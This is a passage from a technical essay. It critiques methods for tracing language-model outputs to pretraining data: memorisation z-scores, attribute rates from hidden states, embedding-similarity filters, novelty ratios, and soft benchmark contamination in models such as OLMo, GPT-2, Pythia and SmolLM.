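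Even above these limits, the z-score doesn't measure how strong a link is. Suppose the model names a food for ten cultures, and one culture has 60% of the food's contributory documents, another has 40%, and the rest have none. The first culture's z-score is about 2.4, so the food doesn't count as memorised for either. If instead one culture has 10.9% of the documents and the other nine have 9.9% each, the first has a z-score of 3.0 and the food counts as memorised for that culture.

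An outlier test whose cut-off depends on the group's size would avoid the impossible cases. One option is Grubbs' test, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its statistics handbook. At the usual 5% level, its two-sided cut-off is about 2.0 for seven values and 3.1 for 50. But the test assumes roughly normally distributed values, and contribution scores probably aren't.

In a partial check in the appendix, the team repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 2, which items with six or more cultures can reach under either formula. The correlation between a culture's documents and its memorised items rose slightly, to 0.69 for food and 0.57 for clothing, although the paper describes these correlations as lower. Agreement with the annotators on clothing was almost unchanged, at 0.840. So the flaw has little effect on those results, but the paper doesn't report how much the lower cut-off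 changed the 46% and 26%.

The rule for small groups may matter more because it probably decided most of the labels. For a newer version of OLMo-7B, the appendix lists between 35 and 107 distinct foods for each of ten cultures. Even if all 110 cultures had 107 foods, there would be only 11,770 pairs of a food and a culture. The 98 diffuse foods account for at least 5,390 of these, which leaves an average of fewer than three cultures for each of the other 2,272 foods. If the original model was similar, it named most foods for five cultures or fewer.

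That rule is very lenient. Suppose the model names a food only for Yemen, but 1% of the food's documents are contributory for Yemen and 50% for India. The food still counts as memorised for Yemen, because the method ignores cultures for which the model didn't name it. Much of the 46% may be foods that only needed to pass this test.

### Is "memorised" the right word?

The only model data the method uses is the list of items generated for each culture. Everything else comes from the corpus. If a person who had never read any of Dolma completed the same 33,000 sentences with the same foods, the method would label the same foods as memorised.

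The label is better justified for a model trained on Dolma. OLMo-7B is unlikely to name nasi lemak for a Malaysian neighbour by chance, and since the team used the version without fine-tuning, the model must have learned the link during pretraining. But the label doesn't show whether the model recalled a statement it had often seen or inferred that a dish with a Malay name probably suits a Malaysian. Researchers would need to change the training data or look inside the model to find out.

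The model may also know an item well even if that item lacks the label. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, researchers found an internal feature for olive oil that was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, which they consider a real association that the model had learned. Under Li and colleagues' rules, if the four countries had equal contribution scores, olive oil could count as memorised for them only if the model also named it for at least 28 other cultures.

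Other researchers use "memorisation" for something that depends on the model. *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, a study of the Pythia models, reports that memorisation increased with model size for factual questions but not for translation or reasoning. A label from MEMOed can change with model size this way only if the larger model names different items or names them for different cultures. "Distinctively associated in the corpus" would describe the label more accurately than "memorised".

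## Attribute rate: how many predicted words belong to the subject

Li and colleagues worked only from the foods and clothes that OLMo named. Researchers can also take a model's internal state partway through its calculations and convert it into a list of likely words. The attribute rate is the share of those words that relate to the subject. It differs from an attribution rate, which requires searching the pretraining corpus, but *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, a paper by Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, uses both names for the same measure.

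### Turning a hidden state into words

A model such as GPT-2 passes every token through a series of layers. At each layer the token has a hidden state, a vector that begins as the token's embedding and changes as the layers add to it:

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+a^{\ell}+m^{\ell}$$

Here *h<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the hidden state after layer *ℓ*. The term *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* comes from the layer's attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m<sup>ℓ</sup>* comes from its MLP sublayer, a small network that processes each token separately.

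After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary (its list of possible tokens), which gives the raw scores it converts into probabilities. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the same step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which words would score highest if the model stopped there. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers).

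Each prompt was the start of a factual sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The team took the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, because the hidden states at earlier tokens in the name can't depend on the whole name. They then listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark".

People often disagree about how closely two words are related, so Geva and colleagues used a prepared list of words for each subject instead of human ratings. If *A<sub>s</sub>* is the list for subject *s*, then

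$$\text{attribute rate}=\frac{|\text{top 50 tokens}\,\cap\,A_s|}{50}\times 100\%$$

A hidden state with 24 of its top 50 tokens on the list has a rate of 48%.

To build each list, the team retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with BM25, the ranking formula that OLMoTrace also uses. They kept only paragraphs with the subject's exact name in the text, page title or section title. Without this filter, a search for the 2020 Summer Olympics could bring in text about the 2004 Games. On average, 58 paragraphs remained per subject for GPT-2 and 54 for GPT-J. The team split these into tokens and dropped duplicates, stopwords and tokens shorter than three characters. The final lists averaged 1,154 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.

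### Results for GPT-2 and GPT-J

The rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50% in the upper ones. There it was well above the rates at the first token of the name, the token just after the name, and the end of the prompt.

| Where the top 50 tokens came from | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the name's input embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single input embedding in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
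| Hidden state in the upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The middle row gives the embeddings an advantage because it uses the highest rate among the subject's tokens. "Pietro Mennea", for example, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so the row uses the highest of four rates. Even so, the upper layers scored much higher, so most of the related words must come from the layers and not from the embeddings.

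To find out which sublayers supply the words that belong to the subject, Geva and colleagues zeroed the contributions of one type of sublayer across ten consecutive layers. Removing GPT-2's early MLP sublayers cut the attribute rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. This is causal evidence about the network's parts, but it doesn't show which documents those parts learned from.

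Reading words from a hidden state is approximate, especially in the early layers, and this could explain some of the rise. The team doubts it explains all of the rise, because the rate also rose in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

The prompts also favour a high rate because the team used only those that the model had completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model. The results therefore describe subjects that the models had some information about.

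The attribute rate counts words related to the subject, even if they don't describe it correctly. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list at layer 40 included "Oilers" and "Canucks", two of his teams, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", for which he never played. If a Wikipedia paragraph about Messier mentions the Islanders and Leafs as opponents, all four words count equally.

The correct answer may not be among the 50 words. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where an attention sublayer passed the correct answer to the end of the prompt, and found that the answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000. A few very poor ranks may have raised that average, but the attribute rate still doesn't measure whether a model can answer a particular question.

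### How the length of the list changes the rate

Some of the 50 tokens would be on the list even if the model picked them at random. The share of the vocabulary that the list covers is a crude estimate of this chance level. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, in which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2, gives GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens.

| Tokens on the list | Share of GPT-2's vocabulary | Expected matches in 50 random tokens |
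| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,154 (average for GPT-2) | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1,200 | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 9.9% | 5.0 |

By this estimate, the 4.1% rate for GPT-2's averaged embeddings is less than twice chance, while a rate of 50% is about 22 times chance. If the list had 5,000 tokens, 4.1% would be below chance.

Extending a list can raise the rate but never lower it. Suppose 20 of a model's top 50 tokens are on a list of 1,200, and the other 30 are random tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Adding 3,800 tokens to the list covers 7.7% of those remaining tokens, so about 2.3 more of the top 50 match and the rate rises from 40% to 44.6%, even though the model hasn't changed. The increase would be larger if the other 30 tokens were loosely related to the subject, as they probably would be. A list of the whole vocabulary would give every model a rate of 100%.

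The true chance level is probably higher than these figures, because models tend to produce common words, which are more likely to appear in any set of paragraphs. A better baseline would compare the words a model produces for one subject with the list for another, such as the words for "Iron Man" with the list for the Indonesian president Sukarno.

### Three word lists from scientific papers

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız used the attribute rate as a point of comparison for their test of how much a model knows about a field. They built their word lists from arXiv papers in artificial intelligence, population biology, economics, and the physics of social systems.

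For each field, they extracted about 300 keywords, such as "reinforcement learning", from the papers' abstracts and merged those with a cosine similarity above 0.85. They then searched the full papers for sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to a keyword. A lower threshold let in loosely related sentences, and a higher one left too little variety. The sentences collected for each keyword form its corpus.

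The team drew two lists of target words from each keyword's corpus for the model to predict. The TF list uses term frequency and leaves out stopwords, words of one or two characters, and any word that appears in more than 80% of the keyword corpora (240 of 300), such as "learning" in artificial intelligence. The TF-IDF list gives more weight to words that are rare in the other corpora and uses a stricter limit of 50% (150 corpora).

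The first version of the paper also required target words to have above-average frequency and a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 to the keyword. An author's name that recurs in papers on reinforcement learning might meet the frequency requirement but not the similarity requirement.

None of these rules determines the attribute rate, which uses a separate list of the most frequent tokens in the keyword's corpus. In the revised version, this list has 1,200 tokens. The first version describes a list of 5,000, although its layer-by-layer charts use about 1,200. The entries for "reinforcement learning" show how much the lists differ:

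| List | Used for | Some of the first entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF targets | Prediction test | replay, policy, rewards, actor |
| TF-IDF targets | Prediction test | imitation, critic, inverse, bandit |
| Frequent tokens, GPT-2 XL | Attribute rate | learning, reinforcement, policy, reward |
| Frequent tokens, Llama 2 | Attribute rate | learning, rein, cement, policy |

"Cement" is on the last list because Llama 2's tokeniser splits "reinforcement" into pieces. The middle piece is presumably "for", which the stopword filter would remove. If "cement" is among Llama 2's top 50 tokens, it counts as a word about reinforcement learning, even if the model associates it with buildings.

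The frequent tokens also include many general scientific terms. For GPT-2 XL, the lists for "machine learning" and "deep learning" share eight of their first 15 tokens, including "data", "training" and "performance". A model could predict all three even if it had learned little about either subject.

In the first version, the attribute rate for GPT-2 XL was 70% to 90%, while Geva and colleagues found a rate close to 50% for the same model. Sharma and colleagues say the rates differ because they chose frequent tokens, which they consider more relevant than everything in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs.

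Another likely reason is that they removed stopwords and short tokens from the model's predictions before taking the top 50, whereas Geva and colleagues describe removing them only from the word lists. If ten of the top 50 tokens are stopwords or fragments, and 24 of the other 40 match, the rate is 48%. Replacing those ten with the next ten tokens that are neither raises the rate to 60%, if the new tokens match as often as the other 40.

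### Testing the measure on retrained models

The prediction test cuts a sentence off just before a target word and records where that word ranks among the model's possible next tokens. For example, one sentence on reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay". (Experience replay is a way of training on stored past events.) A rank of 1 means the model gives the target the highest probability. If the target has several tokens, the test ranks each one given the correct earlier tokens, then averages the ranks.

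Each keyword has 50 such prompts for each target list. In the revised version, the team discards the highest and lowest fifth of the ranks and averages the rest. The first version used the median.

To see whether the scores track knowledge of a field, Sharma and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on different subjects from the M2D2 dataset. They tested the original model and six adapted ones on artificial intelligence. They expected models trained on artificial intelligence or computational linguistics to do best, followed by models trained on artificial intelligence and then on materials science or on culture and the humanities, then the original model, and finally models trained only on the unrelated subjects.

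Anthropic's model Claude wrote a benchmark of unfinished sentences to serve as an independent reference. In one, the missing word is "neuron", the name of the basic computational unit in a neural network. The models came out in the expected order on this benchmark. The TF and TF-IDF prediction ranks agreed with that order, but the attribute rate in the last layer and perplexity did not. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts all the words in a text, including those unrelated to the subject.

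The team found the same pattern with adapted versions of Llama 2. The correlation with Claude's benchmark was 0.97 for ranks on TF targets and 0.89 for TF-IDF targets. The text of the revised version gives no correlation for the attribute rate, and a figure caption describes it only as weaker.

These correlations come from a small number of models. With seven models, as in the GPT-2 XL test, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.98. A correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at that sample size, so a moderate relationship between the attribute rate and the benchmark could easily go undetected.

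The comparison also favours the prediction ranks, because both they and Claude's benchmark test how highly a model ranks a missing word at the end of a sentence, while the attribute rate depends on the keyword alone. A second reference, which the team made from a machine-learning textbook, correlated at 0.99 with their own benchmark, but it too consists of unfinished sentences, so part of the agreement may reflect a general skill at completing technical sentences. The expected order of the adapted models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the format of the test.

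### Why the last-layer rate may have failed

The last layer may be a poor place to measure the attribute rate, because when the input is only "machine learning", the most likely next word is something like "is" or "are". In GPT-2 XL, the probability of subject words began to fall at around layer 30 of 48, as the model moved towards predicting the next word. Further training on text about artificial intelligence changed the attribute rate most in the early and middle layers.

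Sharma and colleagues chose the last layer to compare models with different designs, whose hidden states in earlier layers may not be comparable. They also cite Geva and colleagues' finding that the rate rises through the layers. But the first version's analysis of GPT-2 XL describes the rate as falling once the model starts to focus on the next word.

The layer-by-layer analysis in the first version also differs from Geva and colleagues' method in another way. It normalises each hidden state before converting it to words:

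$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here *μ* and *σ*<sup>2</sup> are the mean and variance of the numbers in the hidden state, *ε* is a small constant, and *γ* and *β* are learned in training. Without this step, the probabilities changed abruptly in the last layers and didn't match the model's real output. Because *γ* and *β* differ across dimensions, normalising can also change which tokens are in the top 50.

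The attribute rate counts matches among the model's top 50 predictions but ignores their order. If training on text about artificial intelligence moves "policy" from 45th place to second for "reinforcement learning", the rate stays the same. Yet a move from 51st to 50th raises it by two percentage points, provided the word that "policy" displaces wasn't also a match. A test based on ranks reflects both changes in proportion to their size.

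The first version partly addresses this with a second measure, the sum of the probabilities of all matching tokens. Two models with 40 matches each have an attribute rate of 80%, but the probabilities might add up to 0.30 for one and 0.05 for the other.

A rate of 70% to 90% also leaves little room for improvement, especially if many of the matches are words like "data" and "performance". A model trained on papers about materials science would probably still predict those words after "machine learning".

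Differences in vocabulary size also complicate comparisons between families of models. A list of 1,200 tokens covers 3.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 but only 0.9% of Llama 3.1's, which has about 128,000. In the first version's comparison of eight models of different sizes and designs, the attribute rate had almost no correlation with Claude's benchmark, although the TF ranks and perplexity were correlated with it. But vocabulary size can't explain the failure among the adapted versions of GPT-2 XL, which all share one vocabulary.

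The attribute rate did give sensible results in one experiment. Sharma and colleagues measured GPT-2 XL repeatedly during further training, after equal numbers of steps on each subject. Rates were best for models whose training ended with artificial intelligence and worst for those that ended with materials science. Most of the change came within the first 500 steps, or 8,000 pieces of text. The finished models in the main test may have trained on unequal amounts of text, because M2D2 contains more on some subjects than on others, and that could have obscured the order.

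### GPT-2 never trained on Wikipedia's pages

An attribute rate of 50% doesn't mean the model learned half of its top words from the reference text. For example, Geva and colleagues compared GPT-2's top words with Wikipedia, which the model's makers had deliberately left out of its training data.

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They removed all Wikipedia documents because many test datasets use Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. They also left out links created after December 2017. Geva and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia dates from October 2021, so some of its paragraphs didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained.

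GPT-2 was not trained on Wikipedia's own pages, but its training data probably included some of their wording, since other websites quote and copy Wikipedia. The statement that the model "was not trained on any part of Wikipedia", in a description hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, is therefore a little too strong. Radford and colleagues found that 2.4% of the eight-token runs in the test portion of WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, also occurred in WebText. Some of these runs are common phrases, but others probably come from copied passages.

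GPT-2 could have learned to associate "Iron Man" with "Marvel" from film reviews, fan sites or news stories. The Wikipedia list works as a reference because Wikipedia uses many of the same words as those sources when it covers the same subject. The list would work just as well for a model whose training text nobody can search.

GPT-J's rate in the upper layers was also close to 50%, although its training text, the Pile, does include Wikipedia. A model can therefore reach a similar rate whether or not the reference source was in its pretraining corpus. The models also differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled test of how much Wikipedia contributes.

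The same problem applies to the lists from arXiv papers. Llama 2's pretraining corpus is unpublished, so nobody can check whether it contains the papers that supplied the words. Sharma and colleagues recommend building new benchmarks from recent text that models can't have seen in training. An attribute rate based on such text could be high even if none of the reference documents were in the corpus.

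Researchers could build the lists from a model's own training text, for example by using paragraphs from the Pile to test Pythia. This would show whether the model associates a subject with the same words as its corpus does, but not whether those paragraphs caused the association. Most of the 50 tokens would also never appear in the model's output.

A true attribution rate for the same 50 tokens would be almost useless, because single tokens nearly always match. It would be close to 100% for "Iron Man", for Sukarno and for 50 tokens picked at random.

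## Embedding filters: matching by meaning

An exact search for "hypertension" misses every document that uses only "high blood pressure". An embedding search can find those documents because it compares vectors instead of strings and accepts any pair whose cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold. It can also accept passages on the same subject that mean something else.

### One term at several thresholds

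*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) compares five medical encoders (programs that compute embeddings) to see whether they can tell if two names refer to the same illness. It gives cosine distances, which are one minus the similarity. As similarities, the scores for "hypertension" are:

| Encoder | "High blood pressure" | "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.772 | 0.476 |
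| B | 0.895 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.824 | 0.695 |
| D | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| E | 0.654 | 0.625 |

Suppose a model writes "hypertension" and the corpus contains only "high blood pressure" and "hypotension". With encoder D and a threshold of 0.95, the search finds neither, so it misses the synonym. At 0.85 it accepts "high blood pressure" and rejects "hypotension". At 0.80 it accepts both, but "hypotension" is a false match because it means the opposite condition.

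A threshold that works for one encoder can fail for another. At 0.85, encoders A, C and E all miss "high blood pressure". With E, only a threshold within a gap of 0.03 would separate the two terms. For some pairs, no threshold works. The encoder BioBERT gives "influenza" and "flu" a similarity of 0.447, lower than its score for any of the test's six pairs of related but different diseases.

The choice of encoder matters even more for abbreviations. According to *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "renal cell carcinoma" and "RCC" is 0.06 and 0.25 with two general-purpose encoders and 0.74 with a medical one.

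Opposites can score highly too. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that "hot" and "cold", or "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as synonyms, since writers use them in the same kinds of sentences. The same problem affects whole statements. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that, in a test of bioinformatics answers, a reference answer still scored as very similar to its negation. An embedding search could therefore match a model's claim to a document that denies it.

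Researchers can choose a threshold by trying several on pairs that people have labelled, but this doesn't remove the errors. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) used this method for hypotheses taken from scientific papers. The best threshold, 0.89, gave an F1 score of only 0.72, and one clearly wrong pair scored 0.875.

Lowering the similarity threshold can only add matches, so a low enough threshold gives any model an attribution rate of 100%. A rate based on embeddings therefore means little unless the researchers also publish the encoder, the threshold and an error rate measured on labelled pairs.

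### Counting related phrases together

Researchers can also use embeddings to choose phrases and then count them by exact search. In *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues did this for Pythia models and the Pile. They used four sets of test questions: translation (WMT), trivia (TriviaQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

The team first took a short phrase from a question and another from its correct answer. They kept the pair if the phrases weren't identical and their cosine similarity was above a threshold. For translation into Spanish, one such pair is "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación". For trivia, the second phrase is always the whole answer.

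They then counted how often the two phrases occur in the same document, however far apart, and dropped pairs that never do. The remaining pairs form what they call a task-gram table. For a question phrase *x* and an answer phrase *y*, they calculated

$$P(y \mid x)=\frac{\text{count of } x \text{ and } y \text{ in the same document}}{\text{count of } x}$$

If "who wrote Dracula" occurs 1,000 times and appears together with "Bram Stoker" 600 times, the ratio is 0.6.

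Finally, the team recorded the probability the model gave to each correct answer phrase and calculated the rank correlation between these probabilities and the ratios. They call this correlation distributional memorisation. A value near 1 would mean that the model gives the highest probabilities to the answers that most often accompany the question's wording in the corpus. They define distributional generalisation as the opposite, so a lower correlation counts as more generalisation.

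This is not an attribution rate. The phrases come from the correct answers in the test sets, and the model may never write them.

### Thresholds and results by task

The thresholds for translation ranged from 0.85 for two-word phrases to 0.70 for five-word phrases. For trivia and MMLU, they were 0.75 for three-word phrases and 0.65 for five-word phrases. Wang and colleagues lowered the thresholds for longer phrases because these rarely align as closely.

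They checked the filter by repeating the trivia test with thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the trend across model sizes stayed the same. This check covers only one task and a narrow range of thresholds, and it doesn't show what happens without the filter. They also warn that the quality of the pairs is highly sensitive to the filtering method.

| Task | Correlation with pair counts | As models get larger |
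| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | Above 0.35 for three-word phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, mainly factual knowledge | Above 0.25 for three-word phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, mainly reasoning | Strongest for five-word phrases | Falls |
| School mathematics | Not significant | A separate measure of generalisation rises |
| Translation | Not significant | Models write more pairs that never occur together in the Pile |

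Trivia had the strongest effect, but a rank correlation of 0.35 means the counts account for only about 12% of the variation in the ranks. The paper is also inconsistent about five-word phrases in trivia, putting their correlation below 0.25 in one sentence and above 0.35 in another.

The team compared these results with a version that has no embedding filter and instead uses an ∞-gram model, which predicts each token from the longest run of preceding text that occurs in the corpus. For trivia and MMLU, the ∞-gram version's correlations were never higher than those for the phrase pairs.

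In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied the ∞-gram version to trivia questions at different points in Pythia's training. The correlation rose early, then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving. About 89% of the runs were at most five tokens long, so the later improvement probably depended on something other than short phrases. The researchers didn't test pair counts, which can reflect links between distant parts of a document.

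The larger models translated better into languages with more matching pairs in the Pile. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models transfer skills between languages instead of copying phrase pairs. But that comparison covered only six languages, and a language with more pairs probably also has more text of every kind.

The rise in unseen pairs appears to contradict Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models match the Pile more. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their own prompts, which did not resemble the Pile. Another possible reason is that they counted unseen pairs without calculating their share of all pairs. The smallest models could hardly translate, so they may have produced few recognisable pairs of any kind.

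### What a high or low correlation means

Perfect recall could produce a low correlation. A model that has memorised every fact in its corpus gives almost every correct answer a probability close to 1, whether the fact appears ten times or ten thousand times. Its probabilities then have little relation to the counts, so the method classifies it as generalising. Wang and colleagues interpret the falling correlation on MMLU's factual questions as a sign that rare knowledge requires generalisation, but better memory for rare facts would also make the correlation fall.

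A high correlation could partly reflect similarity in meaning instead of counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that a model's predictions correlate with how close a word's meaning is to the context, even after accounting for n-gram statistics. Phrases with closely related meanings probably appear in the same documents more often. A model could therefore favour a related answer without having learned that pair.

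The team also had more direct evidence. Using gradients from 50 documents per test example, they estimated that documents with both phrases influenced the model more than documents with only the answer, and that the influence was greatest for trivia in the largest model.

The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the instructions with phrases that were more common or rarer in the corpus. Pythia-12B answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with common wording and 23.2% with rare wording. Rare wording did slightly better in mathematics, though for Pythia-12B the scores were 2.8% with rare wording and 2.7% with common wording.

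### Semantic novelty in SmolLM

An embedding search can also look for output with no close match. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) call a text novel if the pretraining corpus contains nothing similar in meaning. They tested two families of small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

Comparing every output closely with the whole corpus would take too long, so the search has two stages. The team divided the corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and computed one vector for each with an encoder called GIST. For each output, they retrieved the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity to it.

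A second model, ColBERTv2, then compared the output with those chunks in more detail, using a vector for every token. For each output token, it finds the most similar token in the candidate text, then adds up the similarities. The team did this for pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and kept the best score for each piece.

This score is hard to interpret alone. It grows with length, and even human writing that can't be in the corpus resembles something there. The team therefore divided by length and compared the result with human text:

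$$\text{similarity ratio}=\text{median}\left(\frac{s(q)}{\text{mean of } s(h)}\right),\qquad s(x)=\frac{\text{best score of } x}{\text{tokens in } x}$$

Here *q* is a piece of the model's output and *h* is a piece of human text of the same kind. If the model's pieces typically score 0.66 per token and the human pieces average 0.60, the ratio is 1.1, and the model's text is less novel than the human text. A ratio below 1 means the model's text is more novel.

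For open-ended writing, the human text used for comparison was 1,210 long documents from Reddit and scientific papers. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus than the human text was, although the gap shrank as the pieces got longer. When they continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human text, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel.

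Novelty also varied by task. On school mathematics, the models' correct answers were about as close to the corpus as the human solutions, probably because most problems have one obvious method. Results were similar when the task was to rewrite a text, although the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models (those fine-tuned to follow requests) produced text that was more novel than the human text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most models gave answers that were more novel than the reference answers.

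Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in mathematics and TruthfulQA, because nonsense also lacks a close match. This left only 15 mathematics answers for one model. The correctness check also accepted an answer that swallowed gum "can cause a blockage", although the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. The team presents it as an example of novelty.

### Does instruction tuning make a model more novel?

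On all three tasks, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models produced more novel output than the versions without this tuning. Davydov and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning teaches more than style.

The index contains only pretraining text, so anything a model learned from its fine-tuning examples can look novel. When asked about its family, SmolLM2-1.7B without tuning said it had no comment, a response with a ratio of 4.18. The tuned version said it was an AI without personal experiences, a response with a ratio of 0.52. It very likely learned that reply during fine-tuning, and the revised paper acknowledges that such learned behaviour can make a response look more novel. Searching the fine-tuning data too would show how much of the effect remains.

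### How the revision differs from the first version

The first version's leading claim was that models draw on much longer spans of pretraining text than earlier studies had found. The evidence for this is weak, because a 500-token passage can resemble a document on the same subject without deriving from it. This claim isn't among the four main findings that the revision tests for statistical significance.

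| Finding | Results of the tests |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller models are more novel | Holds for SmolLM2 on most tasks, but reverses for its untuned models when they write without a prompt; holds in only two of six comparisons for SmolLM |
| Instruction tuning increases novelty | Holds for SmolLM2 on all three tasks; clear for SmolLM only on TruthfulQA |
| Longer unprompted text is more novel | Holds for all eight models |
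| Text is more novel with a prompt than without | Holds for all eight models, except for one model at 400 tokens |

Davydov and colleagues attribute the weaker results for SmolLM to its limited ability. That wouldn't explain why the size effect reverses for SmolLM2.

The revision also includes a test with a different set of human answers to TruthfulQA. The tuned models remained more novel than the untuned ones, but the two tuned SmolLM2 models swapped ranks. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order, so each model must have had its own human baseline, presumably because each answered different questions correctly. Comparisons between models may therefore depend partly on which questions each model got right.

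Another new check compared the ratios with human judgement. One person read 149 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the tuned version of SmolLM2-1.7B and one from the untuned version, and picked the more novel or creative. These choices agreed with the ratios in 83% of cases, well above chance. However, tuned models often give fuller answers, which could look more creative for that reason alone.

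The revision also changes the scale of the charts. Human text is at 0 in the first version and at 1 in the revision, so readers can't directly compare numbers from the two versions.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Embeddings can also reveal training text that is equivalent to a test question but worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on such text soft contamination. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one basic Python problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and they found a different program in the training data that does the same thing.

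The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the fine-tuning data they obtained for the model. For each test question, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training examples with the highest cosine similarity to it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then classified each candidate as a duplicate or not, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones Flash accepted.

The second step was necessary because similarity alone didn't reliably identify duplicates. Near the bottom of that top 0.1%, almost none of the candidates were duplicates. Above a similarity of 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates, so even a strict threshold would have let in many false matches.

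All the questions in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, had at least one duplicate. So did 76% of those from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Filters of the kind that developers use to remove test questions from training data caught very few of these pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs caught | MBPP pairs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
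| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The comparison may be a little unfair to the filters, because the Olmo team had already removed some overlapping text. Still, if a model solved these problems, a string search would usually miss the equivalent training examples.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the first judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate. But false positives could make the figures too high. That judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as different. The team looked for at least one duplicate among 100 candidates for each question, so even a 1% error rate after the second check would produce at least one false match for 63% of questions that had no duplicates. The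 share of questions whose closest candidate was a duplicate, about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces, is less affected by this problem.

These figures also combine pretraining text with fine-tuning data, so they aren't rates for the pretraining corpus alone.

### Similar examples and equivalent ones

To see whether duplicates affect a model, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half they had left out. Accuracy barely changed on another detective test, although Olmo 3 scored near chance there.

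The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, or four per 10,000 training examples for each question. At that rate, adding rewritten mysteries raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 percentage points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, compared with the same training without them.

Training examples that were merely similar gave no clear benefit. On MuSR, accuracy was 65% to 69% after fine-tuning on the training examples closest to the mysteries. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 37% to 23%.

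The MuSR comparison is weaker than it looks because the corpus contained nothing like these mysteries. The closest examples had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The duplicates also came with worked solutions written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for part of their advantage.

MBPP is a fairer test because the corpus contains many similar Python problems. Similar examples that weren't duplicates raised accuracy by 2.4 points, while duplicates raised it by 7 to 9. But each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the test is too small to establish that duplicates helped more.

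## Memorisation, generalisation and chance matches

A search can show that a term, or something close to it in meaning, occurs in the pretraining corpus. Researchers often take a match as a sign that the model memorised the term and a missing match as a sign that it generalised, but both conclusions depend on assumptions that a search can't test.

### Two tempting inferences

"The term is in the corpus, so the model memorised it" needs three premises:

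1. The model wrote the term.
2. The term occurs in the pretraining corpus.
3. The model wrote the term because of the particular passages that contain it.

"The term is not in the corpus, so the model generalised" needs four:

1. The model wrote the term.
2. A search of the corpus found no match.
3. The search would have found anything in training that could have taught the model the term.
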